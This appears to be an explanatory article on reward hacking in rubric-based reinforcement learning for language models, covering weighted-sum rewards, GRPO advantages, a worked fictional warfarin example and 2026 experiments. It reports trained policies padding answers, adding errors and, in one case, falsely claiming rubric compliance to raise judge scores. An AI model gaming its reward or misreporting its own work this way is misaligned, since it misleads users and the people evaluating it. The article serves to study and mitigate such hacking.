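# Reward hacking in rubric-based training with weighted criteria and penalties

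## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions that have no answer key. For each question, an expert or, more often, another language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. The model in training (the policy) answers the question, and a second language model (the judge) checks the answer against every criterion. The points for the criteria the answer meets are added up to give a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase it.

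*Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on making rubric rewards harder to exploit, describes training with them as a standard way to train language models on tasks without verifiable answers. It also states that a rubric is only a proxy for response quality, and that a policy trained for long enough learns to exploit the difference between the two.

### Why developers use rubrics, and where the practice came from

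In mathematics and programming, a short program can check whether an answer is right by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. A question about drug safety has no such check, because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common and a bad one can contain all the right keywords.

The usual substitute for an exact check was a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models overfit to length, formatting and annotators' biases, and need many human comparisons. A rubric splits a vague judgment into questions that a judge can answer one at a time, and a person can see why an answer got its score. An exact check is then a special case of a rubric, with one criterion of weight one.

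Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, finds the use of rubrics hard to credit to any single paper because developers' prompts for judge models grew more specific until they amounted to checklists. One precursor is Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), which guides training with the same written principles for every prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria and a rubric as a draw from that distribution conditional on one prompt.

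Researchers first used prompt-specific rubrics to test models. HealthBench, released by Arora and colleagues in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Each criterion assigns positive points for something a reply should do or negative points for something it should not. In July 2025, two groups applied the idea to training.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), had a model write checklists of yes/no questions for 130,000 user instructions, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for each question. A judge scored each answer out of 100 on every question, and the weighted average of those scores determined which of two stored answers the policy was trained to prefer. This preference training on fixed pairs is simpler than the loop described below.

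Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to reward the policy's answers as it produced them during training. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. In the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of adding up verdicts on each criterion. This variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy trained on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. The same model, gpt-4o-mini, judged both the training and the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that judge. This is a less likely explanation for the 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

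### The training loop

For each training prompt, the policy writes several answers. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with enough randomness that the answers differed. The policy does not need the rubric for this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the same model on medical and science rubrics. They gave the policy only the user's message, with no system instruction, and showed the rubric only to the judge.

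In the same experiments, the judge received the prompt, one answer and the full list of criteria, and had to return an explanation and a "true" or "false" for each criterion. A criterion with several parts is true only if every part is true, unless the parts are just examples after a phrase like "such as". For a criterion that describes a fault, "true" means the fault is present, so a concise answer gets "false" on "Is overly verbose". A "true" adds points on a positive criterion and subtracts them on a penalty criterion.

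A weighted sum turns the verdicts into one number. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give the basic formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that hold, including negative weights. The denominator is the total positive weight, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no listed fault scores 1, and an answer with enough faults scores below zero. Other papers divide by other totals or give points for avoiding a fault, which changes how much a fault lowers the score.

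Negative weights are more common in formulas than in experiments. HealthBench has them. Gunjal and colleagues worded their pitfall criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and gave points for meeting them. The checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues have only positive weights. So does the training data of Mahmoud and colleagues, although their formula allows negative ones. Findings about faults from these last three studies may not apply to rubrics that subtract points for them.

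The last step changes the policy. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that network with the average of the group. If the answers to one prompt have rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

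$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*OR Else* (2026), a later paper on this family of methods, explains that an answer's advantage is positive if it scored above its group's mean and negative if it scored below. The update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model limit sudden changes to the policy.

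If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Adding 0.3 to all four scores doesn't change the advantages. A criterion therefore has no effect on the update, whatever its weight, if every answer in the group gets the same verdict on it.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) also gets the same advantage, that of the whole answer. A false sentence in an answer that scores well overall therefore becomes more probable along with the rest. Wang and colleagues object that such a reward does not identify which of the policy's decisions earned the score.

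The loop then repeats with the next prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 medical prompts five times, with 16 answers per prompt each time, or about a million graded answers. With that many answers, even a rare quirk of the judge or a small gap in the rubric has a good chance of raising some answer's score.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they call the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They show that, across all stochastic policies, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant, so a rubric that separates good answers from bad cannot be unhackable. However, the result covers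 policies that no training run would reach, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that any given rubric will fail.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that leaves less true reward than the base policy achieved. Its example is a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy. The optimised vehicles block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely and average speed rises, but drivers on the ramps come to a complete stop. Under this definition, a policy whose rubric score doubles while the quality of its answers stays the same has not hacked the reward. A broader definition counts that case too, and is more useful for judging a training run because the score has stopped being evidence of answer quality.

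*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases (such as favoring long answers or answers that include claims of their own quality), and noise. Hacking occurs when training increases the bias term instead of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues describe how hacking can also occur without any error by the judge. If the rubric omits an important fault, a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give the worse answer a higher score.

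None of these definitions includes intention, and the training update uses only a group of answers and their scores. If answers with a stock disclaimer happen to score higher, disclaimers become more common, whether or not anything inside the policy represents the judge, the rubric or an aim of fooling either. A designer can therefore check for reward hacking by comparing the scores with the quality of the answers, without considering the policy's motives.

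A policy can exploit a rubric without seeing it. In the early checklist runs, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking and added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without off-topic material.

Wang and colleagues report a starker case, from science rubrics with only positive weights. Their comparison policy first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, and then trained on the rubric reward. The policy itself saw only prompts and answers, though the imitated answers may have exposed it to some of the rubric's wording. Late in training, it claimed that its answers were complete, factual and in line with the rubric, while leaving out content that the criteria required. When the same judge regraded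 the suspect answers with instructions not to credit such claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

### An invented example: warfarin and ibuprofen

The following rubric and answers are fictional and small enough to work through by hand. A user takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. The rubric has five positive criteria and two penalty criteria.

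| Criterion | Weight | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | +5 | Warns against combining the two drugs without a doctor's advice |
| P2 | +3 | Explains the bleeding risk |
| P3 | +2 | Names an alternative painkiller |
| P4 | +1 | Lists warning signs of bleeding |
| P5 | +1 | Suggests asking a pharmacist |
| N1 | −2 | Makes a false claim |
| N2 | −2 | Buries the warning in material the user did not request |

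The total positive weight is 12. An answer that met only P2 and P3 would score (3 + 2)/12, or about 0.42. Adding a false claim would lower the score to (3 + 2 − 2)/12, or 0.25.

Suppose that the policy has produced five answers to this prompt.

| Answer | Content | Positive criteria that hold | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two sentences: do not combine the drugs unless a doctor has agreed, because together they raise the risk of serious bleeding | P1, P2 | None |
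| B | A long reply with the warning, the reason, an alternative, the warning signs and the advice to ask a pharmacist. It opens with several paragraphs on the history of warfarin, and it claims wrongly that taking ibuprofen with food removes the bleeding risk | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 | N1, N2 |
| C | An accurate, tidy reply that explains the bleeding risk, names an alternative, lists the signs and suggests a pharmacist, but never warns against combining the drugs without a doctor's advice | P2, P3, P4, P5 | None |
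| D | One sentence: do not take them together without asking your doctor | P1 | None |
| E | A refusal: the model cannot help with medical questions | None | None |

The last two columns show the verdicts of a judge that makes no mistakes. The user's safety depends most on P1, and C is the only one of the four substantive answers that fails it. B includes the warning but also a false reassurance that could lead the user to ignore it. E triggers no penalty because neither penalty describes a refusal.

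## What each criterion is worth to the policy

Before training, a designer can learn much of what a rubric reward encourages by scoring a few plausible answers by hand. With the warfarin rubric and an error-free judge, answer A earns 5 + 3 = 8 of the 12 positive points, a score of 0.67. Answer B meets every positive criterion but has both faults, so it earns 12 − 4 = 8 points and also scores 0.67. C earns 7 points (0.58), D earns 5 (0.42) and the refusal, E, earns none.

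Two of these results should worry the designer. B scores the same as A, even though A is short and correct while B is padded and partly false. C scores higher than D despite omitting the warning that D includes.

Both results affect training with GRPO. In a group of these five answers, the mean is 5.6 points and the standard deviation is about 3.0, so A and B each get an advantage of +0.80, C gets +0.47, D gets −0.20 and E gets −1.86. The update makes C more probable and D less probable. The refusal, E, pulls the mean down. Without it, C's advantage would be 0 and D's would be −1.63.

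*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows that a reward based on total points cannot distinguish two sets of verdicts with the same total, which is why A and B tie. A brief, accurate answer that met all five positive criteria would score 1 and beat both, so the rubric does not favor padding in itself. B does well only when the policy rarely produces such an answer.

### Compensation

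C beats D because it makes up the 5 points for the missing warning with 7 points from other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric training for medical questions, calls this compensation, and traces it to the fixed rate that a weighted sum pays for each criterion. If $p_j$ is the probability that the judge finds criterion $j$ to hold, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

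The formula doesn't account for how hard each criterion is to meet. Suppose the policy gives the warning (P1) in 60% of its answers and suggests a pharmacist (P5) in 10%. Giving the warning in 70% of answers would add 0.5/12, or about 0.04, to the expected reward. Suggesting a pharmacist in every answer would add 0.9/12, or 0.075, and takes only one stock sentence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what the optimizer will do. It also measures the incentive on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

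The number of criteria on a topic matters as much as their weights. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) points out that aspects of quality with many heavily weighted criteria dominate the sum, so a policy can raise its reward while neglecting an aspect with few such criteria. In the warfarin rubric, an author might split "lists warning signs of bleeding" into four one-point criteria, for bruising, nosebleeds, black stools and severe headache. If C lists all four, it now earns 10 points and beats A, even though nobody decided that warning signs matter more than the warning.

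Raising the warning's weight puts D ahead of C only if the new weight exceeds the 7 points that C earns without the warning. With a weight of 8, D scores one point more than C. A and B still tie, because both contain the warning. If a rubric has several levels of importance, each weight must exceed the sum of all the weights below it, so the weights grow roughly as 1, 2, 4, 8. HealthBench's weights run from −10 to 10, which leaves room for four such levels with one criterion in each.

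Ordinary weights are much smaller than this. In one experiment in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), hard criteria have a weight of 3 and soft criteria a weight of 1, so four soft criteria would outweigh a hard one under a plain sum. A veto withholds credit when the warning is missing, so other criteria can't make up for it, even without such large weights.

### Three forms of the reward

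Papers differ in how they convert the same verdicts into a reward. Let $S$ be an answer's points after deductions, $P$ the total positive weight and $N$ the total size of the penalties. For the warfarin rubric, $P$ is 12 and $N$ is 4.

The signed sum is the weighted sum introduced earlier, in shorter notation:

$$R_{\text{signed}} = \frac{S}{P}$$

The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues give awards points for each fault that the answer avoids, and divides by the total of all absolute weights. An answer with no faults collects all $N$ of these extra points, and each fault removes its own share, so the numerator is always $S + N$:

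$$R_{\text{avoided}} = \frac{S + N}{P + N}$$

The clipped signed sum, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives as the standard choice, replaces negative scores with zero:

$$R_{\text{clipped}} = \max\left(0, \frac{S}{P}\right)$$

The paper also clips at 1, but a signed sum never exceeds 1, so the upper limit has no effect.

The table adds a sixth answer, F, which consists of the false statement that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. It meets no positive criterion and triggers N1.

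| Answer | Points | Signed sum | Credit for avoided faults | Clipped signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 8 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B: padded and partly false | 8 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| C: no warning | 7 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| D: warning only | 5 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| E: refusal | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| F: false reassurance only | −2 | −0.17 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The first two forms always rank answers to the same prompt identically, because one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other:

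$$R_{\text{avoided}} = \frac{P}{P+N}\, R_{\text{signed}} + \frac{N}{P+N}$$

For the warfarin rubric this is 0.75 times the signed sum plus 0.25. The two forms also give the same GRPO advantages. The added constant cancels, as before, and multiplying every reward by 0.75 shrinks the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean equally, so their ratio stays the same.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* proves this invariance. It is exact when the divisor is the standard deviation alone, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). Some implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses 0.0001, which makes the advantages of answers A to E differ by about 0.01% between the two forms.

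Credit for avoided faults gives E 0.25 for saying nothing, but it doesn't encourage refusals, because every other answer's score has moved too and E's advantage is still −1.86. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used both forms with true negative weights in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained on HealthBench with the signed sum, and on the legal and financial questions of the PRBench benchmark with the other form, to keep rewards between 0 and 1. Because they standardized rewards within each group, the other form changed the range of the rewards but not the advantages.

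The same arithmetic applies when a rubric words a fault positively, as in Gunjal and colleagues' "The response avoids misinformation". Awarding two points for avoiding a fault scores every response two points higher than deducting two points for committing it, provided that the judge's verdicts on the two wordings are exact opposites. If the two wordings lead to different training results, the cause must be something else, such as the judge's verdicts or clipping.

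Outside the standardized group, the forms can disagree on averages over many prompts, because the scaling factor $P/(P+N)$ depends on the rubric. Suppose a policy's signed score rises by 0.10 on the warfarin prompt and falls by 0.09 on a prompt whose rubric has no penalties. Its average signed score goes up. With credit for avoided faults, the gain shrinks to 0.075 while the loss stays at 0.09, so the average goes down.

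If the designer adds another term to the reward, the two forms also differ in how much that term counts relative to the rubric. For example, a penalty of 0.1 for long answers equals 1.2 rubric points under the signed sum and 1.6 under the other form.

### What clipping makes free

Clipping breaks the equivalence. The signed sum in the table scores the false reassurance F below the refusal E, but the clipped reward scores both at zero. A policy trained on the clipped reward therefore has no incentive to refuse rather than tell the user that a dangerous combination is safe.

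Once an answer's clipped score is zero, further faults don't lower it. If the rubric had a third penalty of −2 for advising the user to skip a blood test, an answer with F's false claim and that advice would have a signed score of −0.33, but its clipped score would still be zero. Improvements also don't raise the clipped score until they lift the signed score above zero. An answer with 1 point that adds a 2-point fault loses only 1 point, because its clipped score can't fall below zero. If every answer in a group is at or below zero, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group.

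This happens mostly on hard prompts and early in training, when answers meet few positive criteria. Larger penalties make it more common. If a designer raises the penalties to deter a fault but keeps the clipping, a second fault in a weak answer may no longer lower the reward.

Benchmarks and training code clip scores at different points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that HealthBench's official scoring lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips every answer's score. This choice has a larger effect in training than in evaluation, because GRPO compares individual answers. A designer who needs rewards between 0 and 1 can give credit for avoided faults instead of clipping, which preserves the differences between bad answers.

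Yes-or-no verdicts limit penalties in a similar way, even without clipping. N1 subtracts 2 points whether an answer contains one false claim or five, so false claims after the first add no penalty unless the rubric has separate criteria for them.

### Faults that every answer shares

A criterion has no effect on the update when every answer gets the same verdict, so a penalty cannot remove a fault that all the sampled answers share. If the policy always opens with the history of warfarin, and the judge finds N2 in all 16 answers of a group, even a 200-point penalty would cancel out. The reward in the training log would drop sharply, but the penalty would not change the update.

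The penalty starts to work when at least one answer in a group avoids the fault. If each answer avoids it with probability $q$, a group of $n$ answers contains at least one such answer with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$. When $q$ is 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 and 8% of groups of 8 contain one. Larger groups therefore help with a habit that the policy rarely breaks. Giving the policy some examples without the fault before this stage of training would also help.

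Standardization also means that the size of a penalty matters only relative to the other score differences in the group. If 15 answers have equal scores and the sixteenth differs only by one detected fault, the faulty answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{15}$, about −3.9, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty increases that answer's distance from the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion.

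Some methods change the weights to emphasize criteria that only some answers in the group satisfy. *RuACT* (2026), a paper on criteria that give no training signal, uses one such method as a baseline. The method multiplies a criterion's weight by up to 1.5 when half of the answers satisfy it. When all or none do, the method leaves the weight unchanged, and the criterion still cancels out.

For the five warfarin answers, this rule would break the tie between A and B in B's favor, by about 12.5 points to 11.8. The penalties grow by a factor of 1.32 because each fault appears in only one answer, while the positive weights grow by a factor of 1.48 because two or three answers meet each positive criterion. Emphasizing disagreement can therefore weaken a penalty for a rare fault relative to the criteria that padding helps an answer meet.

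*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) states the general requirement that a GRPO reward should vary whenever the answers in a group differ in quality. Its method totals the positive and negative points separately before combining them, and also records whether an answer met every positive criterion and whether it had no faults. Unlike the plain total, those two records distinguish B from A.

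### When a penalty deters a fault

Real judges miss faults and sometimes report faults that are not there. Suppose that padding gains an answer $G$ points on the positive criteria, and that the penalty for it is $s$ points. The judge reports the fault in a share $d$ of the answers that have it and in a share $f$ of those that don't. Compared with the points for its unpadded content, a padded answer changes by $G - ds$ on average and a clean one by $-fs$. The clean answer has the higher expected reward only if

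$$(d - f)\, s > G$$

B earns 4 more points than A for including the alternative painkiller, the warning signs and the pharmacist. The two penalties also total 4, so the answers tie even with a perfect judge ($d = 1$, $f = 0$). If the judge catches each fault half the time and never reports one that isn't there, the penalties must total more than 8 points for A to score higher on average. If it also reports each fault in 10% of clean answers, they must total more than 10. When $d$ equals $f$, no penalty is large enough, because the average deduction is the same whether or not the fault is present. If detection rates differ between faults, the designer can add up $(d - f)s$ for each fault and compare the sum with $G$.

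$G$ depends on what the policy would write otherwise. A policy that usually writes D would gain 7 points from B's material, so the penalties would have to exceed 7 even with a perfect judge. If the policy can supply the same useful content without padding, $G$ is zero and any penalty deters the fault as long as $d$ is above $f$. The designer should measure $G$ with the judge that training will use, because any false credit from that judge adds to $G$.

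Large penalties can also lower the scores of clean answers through false alarms. With $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, two penalties of 6 points each satisfy the rule, but if the false alarms are independent, about one clean answer in five loses at least 6 points. One false alarm would drop A from 8 points to 2, below D. A better judge avoids this problem because the rule requires smaller penalties when $d$ is higher or $f$ is lower. The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested agreed with a reference panel on between 62% and 93% of criteria, but the rubrics had no negative weights, so these figures do not give $d$ and $f$ for penalties.

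The break-even rule uses expected reward, which GRPO does not follow exactly because it divides by each group's standard deviation. The difference is greatest when one padded answer is grouped with 15 equal clean ones and the judge raises no false alarms. The padded answer's advantage is then +3.9 if the judge misses the fault and −3.9 if the judge catches it and the penalty exceeds $G$. These average to zero at a detection rate of 50%, so the judge has to catch the fault more than half the time to discourage padding, however large the penalty. The rule approximates GRPO more closely in groups where other criteria account for most of the spread in rewards.

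### What the theorem on hackable rewards implies

The preceding calculations compare particular answers, while the definition by Skalse and colleagues covers every pair of policies in a set. In symbols, with $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$, a proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

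Their main theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Then, if neither reward is constant across the set, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The paper's abstract mentions the case in which one reward is constant but omits identical rankings.

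A rubric can rank individual answers correctly and still give the worse policy a higher score. Suppose a doctor values A at 10, D at 9 and E at 0, and the rubric puts them in the same order, with 8, 5 and 0 points. A policy that always writes D earns 5 rubric points and is worth 9 to the doctor. A policy that writes A 70% of the time and otherwise refuses (E) earns 5.6 rubric points on average but is worth only 7 to the doctor.

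For a single prompt, two rewards agree on all such mixtures only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The signed sum and the form with credit for avoided faults are related this way, but a rubric and a doctor's judgment almost certainly are not. The problem remains even if we compare only good policies, because Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward.

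A simpler result in the same paper closely fits rubrics. A cleaning robot's total reward is the sum of fixed rewards for each room it cleans. The proxy is hackable exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each room at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen alone, while their true values are 2.5 and 3.

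The same argument applies to criteria instead of rooms, even when some weights are negative. The warfarin rubric gives 7 points for meeting P2 through P5 and 5 points for meeting only P1, the warning, so it is hackable for anyone who values the warning more than the other four together. Seven criteria allow only 128 combinations of verdicts, so a designer can sort them all by score and look for pairs in the wrong order.

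The theorem applies less directly to a real training run. A maximum answer length makes the problem finite, but a network of fixed size cannot represent every small change to the policy. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token openings, which is more than the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the full set of policies can vary the next-token probabilities after each opening independently. The policies that such a network can represent therefore contain no open set, so the theorem does not settle whether a rubric is hackable on them.

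Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' expected visits to states and actions must not all lie on one line. The result does not establish that a given rubric is such a proxy.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts even a tiny loss of true reward as hacking. How likely a policy is to exploit a hackable rubric depends on which answers it samples and how the judge scores them.

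*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of hackability to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the proxy. The proxy is then hackable only if one policy has the higher proxy score and the other has the higher true reward. A designer can make the same comparison between the trained policy and the one it started from. The rubric provides the proxy scores, but comparing true reward requires a measure of quality that the policy was not trained on.

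## What policies trained on weighted rubrics learn to do

Three experiments from 2026 compared policies before and after ordinary additive rubric training, on measures of quality not used in the training. In medicine, all three found that the trained policy scored higher on rubrics, but language-model judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues set out to study reward hacking itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) each propose a new reward and use the ordinary weighted sum as a baseline.

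| Experiment | Policy | Training judge | Amount of training | Evaluation judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) or GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 5 passes through the prompts, 16 answers per prompt | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | Doubao-mini | 300 steps of 64 prompts, 8 answers per prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.6-luna as a check |
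| Ryu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 passes through the prompts, 16 answers per prompt | GPT-5.4 |

The untrained model in each case is a finished chat model that has had no rubric training. All three experiments took their medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub, a collection in which language models wrote the rubrics, so their medical results are closer to three tests of one set of rubrics than to three independent findings. Because every weight in this medical data is positive, the results do not show how a policy responds to true penalties.

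### Rubric scores and preferences moved apart

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model's on 500 medical test prompts. Three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, these figures were 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those prompts, the judges preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

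The rubric-free judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. Ryu and colleagues reused the instructions with GPT-5.4 as the only judge.

| Rating | Untrained, Mahmoud | Trained, Mahmoud | Untrained, Ryu | Trained, Ryu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.83 | 5.34 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.58 | 1.14 |
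| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.95 | 4.05 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.46 | 4.98 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.94 | 3.29 |

In the first experiment, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and relevance by 1.10. Training with the weak judge roughly doubled the fall in the overall rating. In the second experiment, the trained policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model on the RubricHub test prompts and 7.1% on HealthBench.

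The wording of the judge's instructions may partly explain these margins. The instructions tell the judge to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues tried a second set of instructions on other rewards, but not on the ordinary one, because its win rates were already so low. The 3.1% therefore comes from one judge and one prompt.

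*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used different judges and instructions, and its judges also preferred the untrained model in medicine, though how often varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the comparisons it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. The judges were also instructed to count unnecessary length against an answer.

The paper also uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the policies on HealthBench criteria, which were written by physicians. It calls the score on the prompt-specific criteria "coverage" because these criteria resemble the ones used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which were not used in training. These include, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while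 appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8-billion-parameter policy's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with individual physicians' verdicts on these criteria nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's agreement score). The measured results still depend heavily on the judge. When the judge was Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, the gain in coverage was much larger (17.7 points) and the loss of appropriateness much smaller (8.2 points) than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer who evaluated the policy with Doubao-lite would have seen a large success with a modest side effect.

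The damage also came early. In a repeat of the medical runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps (about 25,600 graded answers) and to 23.8 by step 300.

### Longer answers, with more errors and less of use

The most visible change in every medical experiment was longer answers. Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in the strong-judge run of Mahmoud and colleagues, from about 3,000 to 11,700 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and from 2,432 to 9,195 in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues.

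When a HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion requires an emergency referral that is concise and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. Another user needed an ambulance, and the policy wrote 2,165 characters before advising them to call 911.

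Ryu and colleagues show a policy answering a question about coughing and allergies. It signs off with "Stay well!" and the model's name, then starts again under a new heading. It does this several times, listing the same three antihistamines each time. In a physics problem, the policy correctly calculates the work done by a force around a circle. It then adds a verification step that is of no use to the user and wrongly calls the force conservative. That would make the work zero, and the policy explains the contradiction away.

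Ryu and colleagues measured such padding by splitting each answer into units of about a sentence and asking GPT-5.4 which were both necessary and factually correct. The share that were, which they call precision, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, while rubric coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%. If both kinds of sentence are equally long, the useful text in an average answer grew from about 1,100 characters to 2,300, and the rest grew from about 1,300 to 6,900. The policy therefore added four to five times as much other text as useful text.

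The errors seem to occur mainly because the answers make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. When the policy met more of the criteria that require content, its answers contained more claims and more incorrect ones, but the share that were incorrect hardly changed. The number of errors may matter more than the rate to a user who acts on a single false reassurance.

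### Which criteria improved

Most criteria in a RubricHub rubric reward a response for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge must check, and measured how often the untrained and trained policies satisfied each kind.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
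| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a required style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Respects a constraint, such as not inventing facts | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
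| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group. All the absence-based criteria here have positive weights.

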